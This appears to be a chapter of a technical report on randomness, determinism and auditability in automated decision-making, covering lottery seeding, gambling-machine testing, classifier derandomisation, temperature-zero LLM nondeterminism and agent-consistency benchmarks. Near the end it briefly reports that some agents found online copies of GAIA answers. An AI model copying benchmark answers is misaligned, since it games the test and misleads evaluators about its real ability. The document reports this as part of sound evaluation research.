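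Public sources of randomness can be rigged or distrusted. Dice can be weighted, and someone could chill some of a lottery's balls and pick out the cold ones. The US standards institute NIST publishes new random numbers every few minutes, but some people distrust them because of the institute's past dealings with the National Security Agency. Kroll and colleagues therefore recommend mixing numbers from several sources, since the result is unpredictable as long as at least one contributor chose at random.

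Often the controller or the data it uses must stay secret. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing why it is true. An operator can publish commitments to the controller, its input and its decision, then prove that the controller gives that decision on that input without revealing any of them. CITP Blog's *Accountable Algorithms* describes a checkpoint that searches everyone on a secret list and a random 5 per cent of everyone else. Cryptography would let a traveller confirm that a search was correct without learning whether they were on the list or chosen at random.

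None of this shows that the rule is good. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies to Kroll and colleagues that bias often comes from society rather than the code, so technical tools alone can't guarantee its absence. A commitment also produces evidence only while the machine is in use. Before deployment, an auditor can check that the machine will make commitments and that the source of public randomness is sound, but has no real draws to examine.

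### The visa lottery that was not random

In 2011 the US State Department had to void the 2012 diversity visa lottery because its program had not drawn the winners at random. The law requires the Department to issue 50,000 of these visas a year, in random order, to people from countries that send few immigrants. *Smirnov v. Clinton* (D.C. Circuit, 2012), a federal appeals court's judgment in a case brought by some of the winners, describes the failure. The lottery received almost 15 million applications. The program was supposed to number them, shuffle the numbers within each region and select the applications at the top of each shuffled list.

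The Department posted the results on 1 May 2011, and people soon complained that nearly all the winners had applied on the first two days of the 30-day application period. About 22,000 winners had already seen their results when the Department closed the site on 5 May. The State Department's *Important Notice regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program* (2011) said that a computer error had prevented a "fair, random selection". The new "randomizer" had taken applications in the order in which the database stored them, instead of randomising them, so 98 per cent of the winners came from those two days. A random draw would have produced about 7 per cent if applications had arrived evenly. The Department held a second draw in July, in which most of the people who sued did not win, and the D.C. Circuit upheld its decision.

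The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) explains how this happened. Managers had switched from a commercial program that had worked for years to a new one from a contractor. The tests checked that each region had the right limit and that the total number of winners was correct, but not that the order was random. The Department's independent testing team took no part. Even a test with ten applications would have revealed the fault, because a working shuffle leaves ten applications in their original order only about once in 3.6 million tries.

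The faulty program was, in effect, deterministic. If someone had replayed it on the same stored applications, it would have picked the same winners, which might have reassured them. But the replay could not have revealed the error, because the requirement was about the probabilities of winning.

Kroll and colleagues propose that the Department publish commitments to its program and to the applications, derive a seed partly from a public ceremony, and prove that the program, applications and seed gave the announced result. This would make favouritism much harder. It would also help winners, some of whom risk reprisals at home from people who think the US government picked them as a reward for secret collaboration. But the redesign alone would not have caught the 2011 error, because a commitment to a faulty program shows only that the Department ran that program. Kroll and colleagues also want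 an oversight body to check that the code does what the law requires.

### Testing gambling machines before approval

Gambling regulators routinely approve machines whose results are meant to be unpredictable. Under the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2026), a machine's "control program" includes the code that generates random numbers and the code that turns them into game results. The regulation covers evaluation by the Board, a field test and final approval of new machines, and lets registered private laboratories inspect and certify them. Changing the control program counts as modifying the machine, which has a separate approval procedure.

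New Mexico sets a numerical standard. Under the New Mexico Administrative Code, a gaming machine's generator must satisfy at least a 99 per cent confidence level in a chi-squared test, which compares how often each result occurs with how often it should. If result $i$ occurs $O_i$ times and the expected number is $E_i$, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}.$$

Suppose a generator should produce the numbers 1 to 10 equally often, and a laboratory draws 10,000 numbers. If 7 comes up 1,150 times and the others about 983 times each, the chi-squared statistic is about 25. A sound generator would give a statistic above 21.7 in only about 1% of tests, so this one fails on the usual reading of the rule.

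Counting results is not enough, however, because a generator that repeatedly produced the numbers 1 to 10 in order would score a perfect zero although anyone could predict it. The New Mexico rule and the British standard for online gambling, the Gambling Commission's *RTS 7*, both have further requirements. Under *RTS 7*, predicting the next number should be computationally infeasible without complete knowledge of the algorithm and the seed. Seeding must not make the numbers predictable, and two copies of a generator must not produce the same sequence. During play, games must use the numbers in the order they receive them and may not discard any to change the outcome. Compliance is a condition of the operator's licence, and the Gambling Commission requires independent testing for some of its standards.

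Laboratories combine statistical tests with code review. GLI's *Certificate of Integrity* for one online gambling company bases its approval of the random number generator on both, and limits the finding to the software and hardware the laboratory examined.

These rules show that an auditor can approve a randomised machine before use without predicting its results. The auditor checks separately whether the draws have the stated probabilities and whether those probabilities are acceptable. The second check is simple for a slot machine, because a fixed table turns each draw into a win or a loss. For a car or a delivery robot, the effect of a draw depends on the machine's surroundings. A certified generator would let an auditor trust the probabilities in a controller's tables, which a model checker needs, but the auditor would still have to find out what happens when the controller acts on them.

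### Making a randomised classifier deterministic

A builder can also remove the random draws and try to keep their overall effect, which is called derandomisation. Cotter and colleagues study this for classifiers that answer yes or no. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the randomised classifier says yes to case $x$, and let $\hat f(x)$ be the deterministic classifier's answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. They compare the two classifiers' averages over many cases, such as the share of a group that gets a yes or the rate of false alarms. They don't require $\hat f$ to match $f$ on each case, which is impossible when $f(x)$ is 0.5.

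Even averages can't always match. If $E(f)$ and $E(\hat f)$ are the two classifiers' averages on some measure of this kind, Cotter and colleagues prove that there is always a measure for which every deterministic classifier has

$$|E(f) - E(\hat f)| \geq \max_x \, \Pr(x)\,\min\{f(x),\, 1 - f(x)\}.$$

Derandomisation must do badly on some measure if one kind of case is common and the original classifier gives it a probability far from both 0 and 1. Suppose 20 per cent of loan applications are identical and the randomised classifier approves half of them. Approved applications of this kind then make up 10 per cent of the total. A deterministic classifier must approve all of them or none, so the figure becomes 20 per cent or zero, which is wrong by 10 percentage points either way. For the school with 100 identical applications and 50 places, the bound is 0.5, or 50 percentage points.

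#### Thresholding

The standard method, thresholding, is to return yes whenever $f(x)$ is greater than ½. This works well if $f(x)$ is close to 0 or 1 for most cases, because the error is at most the average of $\min\{f(x), 1 - f(x)\}$. But it can go badly wrong, as in Cotter and colleagues' example of a classifier that returns yes with probability 0.51 for everyone. After thresholding, it returns yes for everyone, although the original returned no 49 per cent of the time. The corridor robot that went right 51 per cent of the time got stuck for the same reason.

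#### Hashing

The alternative is to give each case its own fixed number that looks random. A hash function $h$ turns the details of case $x$ into a whole number from 1 to $k$, and the classifier says yes if

$$f(x) \geq \frac{2h(x) - 1}{2k}.$$

With $k = 100$, the right-hand side can be 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995. If $f(x) = 0.51$ for everyone, the classifier accepts cases whose number is 51 or less, which is about 51 per cent of them. The same application always gets the same answer, so resubmitting it does not help.

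The match improves as cases become more varied. With $N$ different and equally common cases, the share of yeses has a standard deviation of at most about $\sqrt{0.51 \times 0.49 / N}$ over the choice of hash function. That bound is half a percentage point for 10,000 different cases, and 50 points when all cases are identical, because everyone then gets the same answer.

Cotter and colleagues tried both methods on six sets of data, along with a third that they call variable binning. The randomised classifiers each chose at random among three to five deterministic ones. Variable binning sorts the cases into groups and splits each group between the deterministic classifiers in proportion to their probabilities. In the main experiment, performance was the sum of four true positive rates, where a true positive rate is the share of real positives that the classifier finds. These are the differences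 from the randomised classifier on test data:

| Data | Thresholding | Hashing | Variable binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Wiki Toxicity | 0.024 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Business | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Crime | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| Adult | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| COMPAS | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

Hashing was much closer than thresholding on the Law School data, where the task was to predict who would pass the bar exam. On COMPAS, where the task was to predict reoffending, thresholding was better by only 0.003 in a sum of four rates, which hardly matters. Variable binning did well in this experiment but less well in a second one, where the classifiers predicted quantities and the distribution of predictions had to be similar for a protected group and for everyone. On the Wiki Toxicity data, variable binning changed the gap between the two distributions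 by up to 0.18, compared with 0.01 for hashing.

These results apply to single decisions about varied cases and don't carry over to every controller. In the corridor, the robot observes the same thing at every step, so a hash of the observation is always the same number and the robot always goes right or always goes left. Hashing the observation together with the step number would let its moves vary, but the robot would then have to count its steps. That would make it a deterministic controller with memory, whose hash function works as a seeded generator.

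### Similar people, opposite answers

Cotter and colleagues warn that hashing treats near-identical people differently. If two applicants' incomes differ by one pound and each has a 0.51 probability of a yes, the hash function gives them unrelated numbers, so they get opposite answers with probability $2 \times 0.51 \times 0.49$, or almost exactly ½. In their acknowledgements, Cotter and colleagues thank Nathan Srebro for remarking that replacing a random choice with an arbitrary one isn't necessarily an improvement.

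Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, make this criticism precise and offer a repair. They start with a distance $d(x, x')$ between 0 and 1 that measures how different two people are. A randomised classifier is fair in their sense if

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \leq \alpha\, d(x, x') + \beta$$

for every pair, so that similar people have similar probabilities of a yes. A method of derandomisation is fair if the probability that it gives two people opposite answers obeys the same kind of limit. Wu and colleagues prove that plain hashing can be almost as unfair as tossing a separate coin for each person, even if the original classifier was perfectly fair.

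One remedy is to draw a single threshold $r$ at random and say yes to everyone with $f(x) \geq r$. Two people get opposite answers only if $r$ falls between their probabilities, which happens with probability $|f(x) - f(x')|$, so this method is exactly as fair as the original. But the share of people who get a yes can be far from the average probability. If everyone's probability is 0.51, the method says yes to everyone or to no one.

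The repair combines the two ideas. It first sorts people into groups with a locality-sensitive hash function, which separates two people with probability equal to the distance between them. It then uses an ordinary hash function to give each group its own threshold. Two people in the same group share a threshold, so they get opposite answers with probability $|f(x) - f(x')|$. Two people in different groups have independent thresholds. If $f(x) \leq f(x')$, the overall probability of opposite answers works out, apart from a small rounding error, as

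$$|f(x) - f(x')| + 2 f(x)\,(1 - f(x'))\, d(x, x').$$

The second term is at most $\tfrac{1}{2} d(x, x')$, so the method adds at most ½ to $\alpha$. For two applicants at distance 0.05 who both have a probability of 0.51, the chance of opposite answers falls from 50 per cent with plain hashing to 2.5 per cent with this method.

That figure is an average over possible hash functions, but a builder has to choose one. In an example from Wu and colleagues, with 500 possible thresholds and $\alpha = 1$, the classifier drawn has at least a 75 per cent chance of giving the same treatment to both members of at least 76 per cent of pairs within distance 0.05. This is a worst-case guarantee, so actual results could be better.

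Large groups make the averages less accurate. If everyone's probability of a yes is 0.51 and there are 25 groups of equal size, the share of yeses has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Someone also has to decide what makes two people similar, and suitable hash functions don't exist for every measure of distance. If applications can vary continuously, any deterministic classifier that accepts some applicants and refuses others will give different answers to some pairs of almost identical applicants, because one could change a refused application into an accepted one in tiny steps, and the answer must switch at some step.

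A builder can also choose a convenient hash function, just as they can choose a convenient seed. To get a yes for an applicant with a probability of 0.51, the builder would need to try only about two hash functions on average, and the finished classifier would still be deterministic and repeatable. If the builder published the function early to avoid suspicion, applicants could calculate which small changes to their forms would get them a yes. A commitment made before applications open, combined with public dice rolled after they close, deals with both problems.

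## Whether deterministic policies behave predictably in use

A controller that is deterministic by design can still respond differently to the same input when it runs. This is well documented for language models, which builders use as controllers in agents. The input is the whole conversation so far, including the results of tools such as a web search, and an action is a reply or another use of a tool. Even with the setting that turns off its deliberate randomness, a language model often responds differently to the same input. An agent that repeated itself exactly could also surprise the people using it.

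### Temperature zero

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible token $i$ a score $z_i$, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

$T$ is the temperature. Suppose there are two tokens, with scores 2 and 1. The first has probability 0.73 at a temperature of 1, 0.88 at 0.5 and 0.99995 at 0.1. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score. The same text should then always lead to the same next token, and so to the same complete answer.

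*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 Thinking Machines study by Horace He, notes that language models give varying answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, both on commercial services and in popular open-source programs that people run on their own hardware.

### Sums that depend on their order

The variation starts with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and a token's score is the sum of 10.0 and four contributions of 0.04. If the computer starts with 10.0 and adds the contributions one at a time, each addition gives 10.04, which rounds back to 10.0. If it adds the contributions together first, it gets 0.16, and 10.0 + 0.16 rounds to 10.2. A rival token with a score of 10.1 therefore ranks higher only in the first case.

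Real computers keep more digits, but a large language model does billions of additions for each token. Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

Rounding alone doesn't make a computer's results vary, because adding the same numbers in the same order always produces the same error. The software that runs a language model rarely adds numbers in the order in which a graphics processor's parallel cores finish, although people often blame varying results on the fact that this order can vary. When Thinking Machines repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor, the results were identical.

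The order in which a server adds numbers depends on other people's requests. The server handles several requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide a sum among its cores depends on the size of the batch. In one test, Thinking Machines multiplied a row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row should have been the same, but they differed by up to 1,669. The individual terms in the sums were as large as a million.

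A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would give the same answers. But each user sends only one of those requests and can't see the rest, so the answers look random to that user, like the lane changes of a car that reacts to a hidden sensor reading.

#### Eighty answers to one question

Thinking Machines gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct answers, each 1,000 tokens long. The most common one appeared only 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8 per cent of the time. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

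Small chances of divergence add up over a long run. If two runs have a 0.25 per cent chance of diverging at each token, 8 per cent of pairs are still identical after 1,000 tokens and practically none after 10,000. Few readers would mind if two runs gave different but true statements, but some of an agent's tokens determine what it does, such as which booking it cancels.

*SABER* (2025) compared deviations in actions that change data, such as cancelling a booking, with deviations in actions that only look something up. For leading models, each additional deviation in a data-changing action cut the odds of success by up to 92 per cent on airline tasks and 96 per cent on retail tasks. Deviations in look-up actions had little or no effect. If an agent would otherwise succeed 80 per cent of the time (odds of 4 to 1), a 92 per cent cut in the odds lowers its chance of success to 24 per cent. These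 deviations have many causes besides rounding, but these results suggest that auditors should worry most about runs that diverge just before an irreversible step.

Unintended variation also weakens the strongest argument for determinism, that it stops people from getting what they want by trying again. If an agent at temperature zero refuses a request, the same person may get a different answer by sending the same words when the server is busier.

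### Making a server repeat itself

The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. Thinking Machines did this for the three operations in a language model that add up long lists of numbers. One of them, attention, combines information from earlier tokens. If there are 1,000 earlier tokens, ordinary software might give 250 to each of four cores, and split them differently when the batch size changes. The new version always uses blocks of 256, so it splits the 1,000 tokens into three full blocks and one of 232. With all three operations changed, the 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

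Repeatable software runs more slowly. Ordinary software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers from a smaller model on one processor. The repeatable version took 55 seconds at first and 42 after an improvement to the attention step, about 60 per cent longer than the ordinary software. Thinking Machines had made little effort to optimise it. Morph, which sells software for editing code, puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34 per cent in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026). A company that answers casual questions may not want to accept that delay, but it looks modest for an agent whose failures engineers need to reproduce.

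Even this kind of repeatability holds only on the same hardware and software, so an auditor who relies on exact replay has to specify both, and the operator has to keep using them.

The programs that train models and the programs that run them also often do their arithmetic slightly differently, so one network can behave as two slightly different controllers. In one Thinking Machines experiment, the reward collapsed partway through training unless the researchers corrected for this difference. When they made the arithmetic identical, the two programs' probabilities agreed exactly and training went smoothly without the correction. An auditor who tests a model on one system while customers use it on another faces the same discrepancy.

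Deliberate changes can affect predictability more than rounding does. Rabanser and colleagues note that companies often update their models, and that even minor changes to a builder's instructions can alter an agent's behaviour. An agent that gives the same answer each time a request is repeated this month may consistently give a different answer to some of those requests next month.

### Timing

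For robots and cars, the time an observation arrives is another hidden input. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second takes 20 pictures a second and follows a deterministic rule to brake as soon as a picture shows an obstacle within 30 metres. The car moves one metre between pictures, so it starts to brake anywhere from 30 to 29 metres away, depending on when the camera takes its pictures. If the computer is sometimes a tenth of a second late, the distance can fall to 27 metres.

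A few metres may not matter much to a car with plenty of room to stop. But if another rule makes the car overtake when the gap in the oncoming traffic is longer than 200 metres and wait otherwise, a difference of one metre can determine whether it overtakes or waits, after which the two runs have little in common. Guaranteed limits on delay, like those in the nuclear regulator's timing definition, reduce this variation but can't remove it while the rule has a sharp threshold.

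Testers can remove the effect of varying response times in a simulator by pausing the simulated world until the controller has responded. The controller then repeats its behaviour in the test but may not do so on the road. Simulators can also add variation of their own. Mazouni and colleagues, for example, could not fully control the random draws in CARLA. If two runs of a deterministic driving controller differ in CARLA, a tester can't assume the controller caused the difference.

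### Five attempts at the same task

Rabanser and colleagues measured how much agents vary when they repeat whole tasks. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from March 2024 to May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was a set of 165 questions from GAIA, which require web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, in which the agent serves a simulated customer and passes if it leaves the airline's database in the right state. They used only the 26 verified airline tasks because earlier checks had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the marking key.

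Rabanser and colleagues planned to run each task five times, at temperature zero where possible. Six of the 15 models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Users couldn't change the temperature of these models, so they ran on their default settings, which may have included deliberate random sampling. The surroundings also varied, because GAIA agents browse the live web and a language model plays the τ-bench customer. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the variation at temperature zero to causes such as rounding and server load, but the design can't separate these from changes in the surroundings. The results are better evidence of how repeatable agents are in realistic use than of how much rounding reduces repeatability.

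Their outcome-consistency score, $C$, is the average over all tasks of $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of runs on a task that succeed. With five runs per task, a task scores 1 if all five runs have the same result, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if only three do. The share of pairs of runs on the same task that have the same result is then $(3 + 5C)/8$, so a score of 0.6 means that 75 per cent of pairs agree. The score is slightly inflated when there are few runs. An agent whose success depended on a fair coin would score 0.2 on average over five runs, because four or five results would sometimes match by chance.

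The first published scores were lower because of a mistake in the formula, which Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains. The formula gave zero to every task on which the runs did not all have the same result, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five on every task would have scored 0 instead of 0.36. The old scores can still be read as the share of tasks on which every run had the same result. In an earlier version of Princeton's τ-bench results, which lists 13 agents, the most consistent agent had the same result in all five runs on 20 of the 26 tasks, and the least consistent did so on 8.

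#### The scores

With the corrected formula, the 15 agents' average scores across the two benchmarks ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. On GAIA alone, Princeton University's *Benchmark: GAIA* gives scores from 0.58 to 0.84. Results for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku illustrate how the scores relate to success rates. Their τ-bench figures come from Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for the other two models.

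| Model | GAIA, success rate | GAIA, outcome consistency | τ-bench, success rate | τ-bench, outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 12.9% | 0.84 | 20.5% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 33.2% | 0.58 | 60.3% | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 62.8% | 0.60 | 79.5% | 0.83 |

For GPT-5.2, a score of 0.58 means that in about 26 per cent of pairs of attempts at the same GAIA question, one attempt succeeded and the other failed. GPT-5.5 answered almost twice as many questions correctly but was hardly more consistent.

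The τ-bench differences are too small to rank these models. The paper describes five runs per task, but its percentages fit only three runs per task. For example, 79.5 per cent is 62 successes in 78 runs. With three runs per task, the scores imply that all three agreed on 21 of the 26 tasks for GPT-5.5, 20 for GPT-5.2 and 19 for Claude 3 Haiku.

Agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order of those actions. If one run searches, reads and calculates, and another reads, searches and calculates, the two match perfectly on the first measure, which compares how often each kind of action occurs. They score 0.33 on the measure of order, because turning one three-step sequence into the other takes two edits. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for kinds of action and 0.53 for order. An auditor who checks that an agent has the right tools will therefore find more regularity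 than one who approves a procedure step by step.

### Consistent failure

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a problem. A weak agent can also be consistent because it nearly always fails. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, shares the highest consistency score on GAIA although it answered only about one question in eight correctly.

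The scoring formula favours such an agent because an average of squares is at least the square of the average. An agent with overall success rate $a$ therefore can't score below $(2a-1)^2$, which is 0.55 for Claude 3 Haiku on GAIA and 0.07 for GPT-5.5. A fairer comparison uses the earlier split between variation across scenarios and variation within them. Differences between repeat attempts at the same question account for about 36 per cent of the variation in Claude 3 Haiku's results, 43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 47 per cent for GPT-5.2. Claude 3 Haiku is still the most consistent of the three, but by a much smaller margin than in the scores.

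Greater capability does not necessarily make an agent erratic. Three agents that answered between 68 and 80 per cent of the GAIA questions also scored 0.84.

Faults in a test can produce consistency too. Princeton University's software initially lacked a necessary component, so agents failed every GAIA task that involved an Excel spreadsheet until the university corrected the software for the final results. Some agents also found copies of the GAIA answers online. An agent that copies the answer will succeed on every run, but an auditor can't infer from this how it will do on questions whose answers aren't online.

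### Knowing when an agent will fail

Knowing that an agent repeats its past failures doesn't help users with new tasks, so they need some other warning of failure. After every task, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence of success from 0 to 100, then compared the ratings with the results in two ways.

On τ-bench, the average gap between confidence and the actual success rate was 67 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku and 11 for GPT-5.5. The probability that a randomly chosen success came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure was 0.41 for Claude 3 Haiku, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.72 for GPT-5.5. Yet the two models' results were about equally repeatable, so repeatability did little to help a user foresee a failure.

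Across all the models, the gap between confidence and success has shrunk in recent releases. Models have become better at telling their likely successes from their likely failures on τ-bench, but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse. A user may therefore know that an agent is right 80 per cent of the time without knowing which answers to check.

### The same request in different words

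People rarely phrase a request the same way twice. To test whether rewording matters, Rabanser and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, write five new versions of each task, with the typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users. They divided the success rate on the new versions by the original rate, and counted any ratio above 1 as 1.

On GAIA, the ratios ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. GPT-5.5 scored 0.91 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.73. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 33 to about 24 per cent, a drop too large to be ordinary variation between runs. Rewording did less harm on τ-bench, where GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading can't lead it far wrong. On GAIA, a slightly different reading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and the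 error then grows.

Technical problems affected most agents less. When the researchers made a fifth of tool calls fail at first, or changed the names and formats of data, most success rates barely changed. Someone who tested an agent only against failed tool calls could easily overestimate how well it would handle its users.

Some of the new wordings were not equivalent to the old ones. One original question asked for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A new version asked for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer had to identify the city. A ratio of 1.00 also doesn't prove that wording is irrelevant, because it compares only averages. If rewording made an agent fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail, the ratio would still be 1.00.

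Fixing the server's arithmetic would not remove this sensitivity to wording. Suppose an agent always gives the same answer to the same words, and four out of five ways of asking for a refund lead it to the right decision. A customer who doesn't know which wordings work has an 80 per cent chance of success, the same as with an agent that decides at random with those odds. Repeatability helps the customer only after they have found a wording that works, and it helps a dishonest customer in the same way. Spammers exploit the same weakness when they send slight variants of a message to a deterministic filter.

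### Repeated runs in evaluation reports

Many published test results leave out repeatability. Rabanser and colleagues write that agent benchmarks typically report one success rate from one run in a fixed environment. Researchers at Princeton University said in comments to the US standards institute NIST that benchmark evaluations focus almost exclusively on accuracy.

When evaluators do repeat runs, the score depends heavily on how they combine the results. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, while pass^k requires all $k$ to succeed. If an agent succeeds at every task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$ and pass^k is $p^k$. With $p = 0.8$ and $k = 5$, pass@k is 99.97 per cent and pass^k is 33 per cent. A perfectly repeatable agent that solves 80 per cent of the tasks scores 80 per cent on both, so the gap between the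 two measures shows how far an agent is from repeating itself. Pass@k is appropriate when a programmer can try several pieces of code and keep one that works, and pass^k is appropriate when an agent issues refunds without supervision.

Agents may become so accurate that their inconsistency no longer matters. An agent that succeeds at each task 99.9 per cent of the time scores 0.996 for consistency, whether or not its rare failures follow a pattern. In a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that this could happen. But they think autonomous agents in high-stakes work would need success rates of 99.9 to 99.999 per cent, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach them. They also admit that the choice of measures is partly subjective. The newest model in the final study dates from May 2026, so the scores may not hold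 for later models.

The post also suggests, more speculatively, that agents could explore different strategies during development and follow one consistent plan once deployed. Montenegro and colleagues do much the same when they remove the noise from a controller after training. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set a minimum level of consistency before releasing an agent, and that they state requirements as rates, such as success on at least 95 per cent of runs.

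If a server always returns the same output for the same input, running a prompt five times in the same simulated environment reveals no more than running it once. Testers would learn more by wording the request in five different ways.
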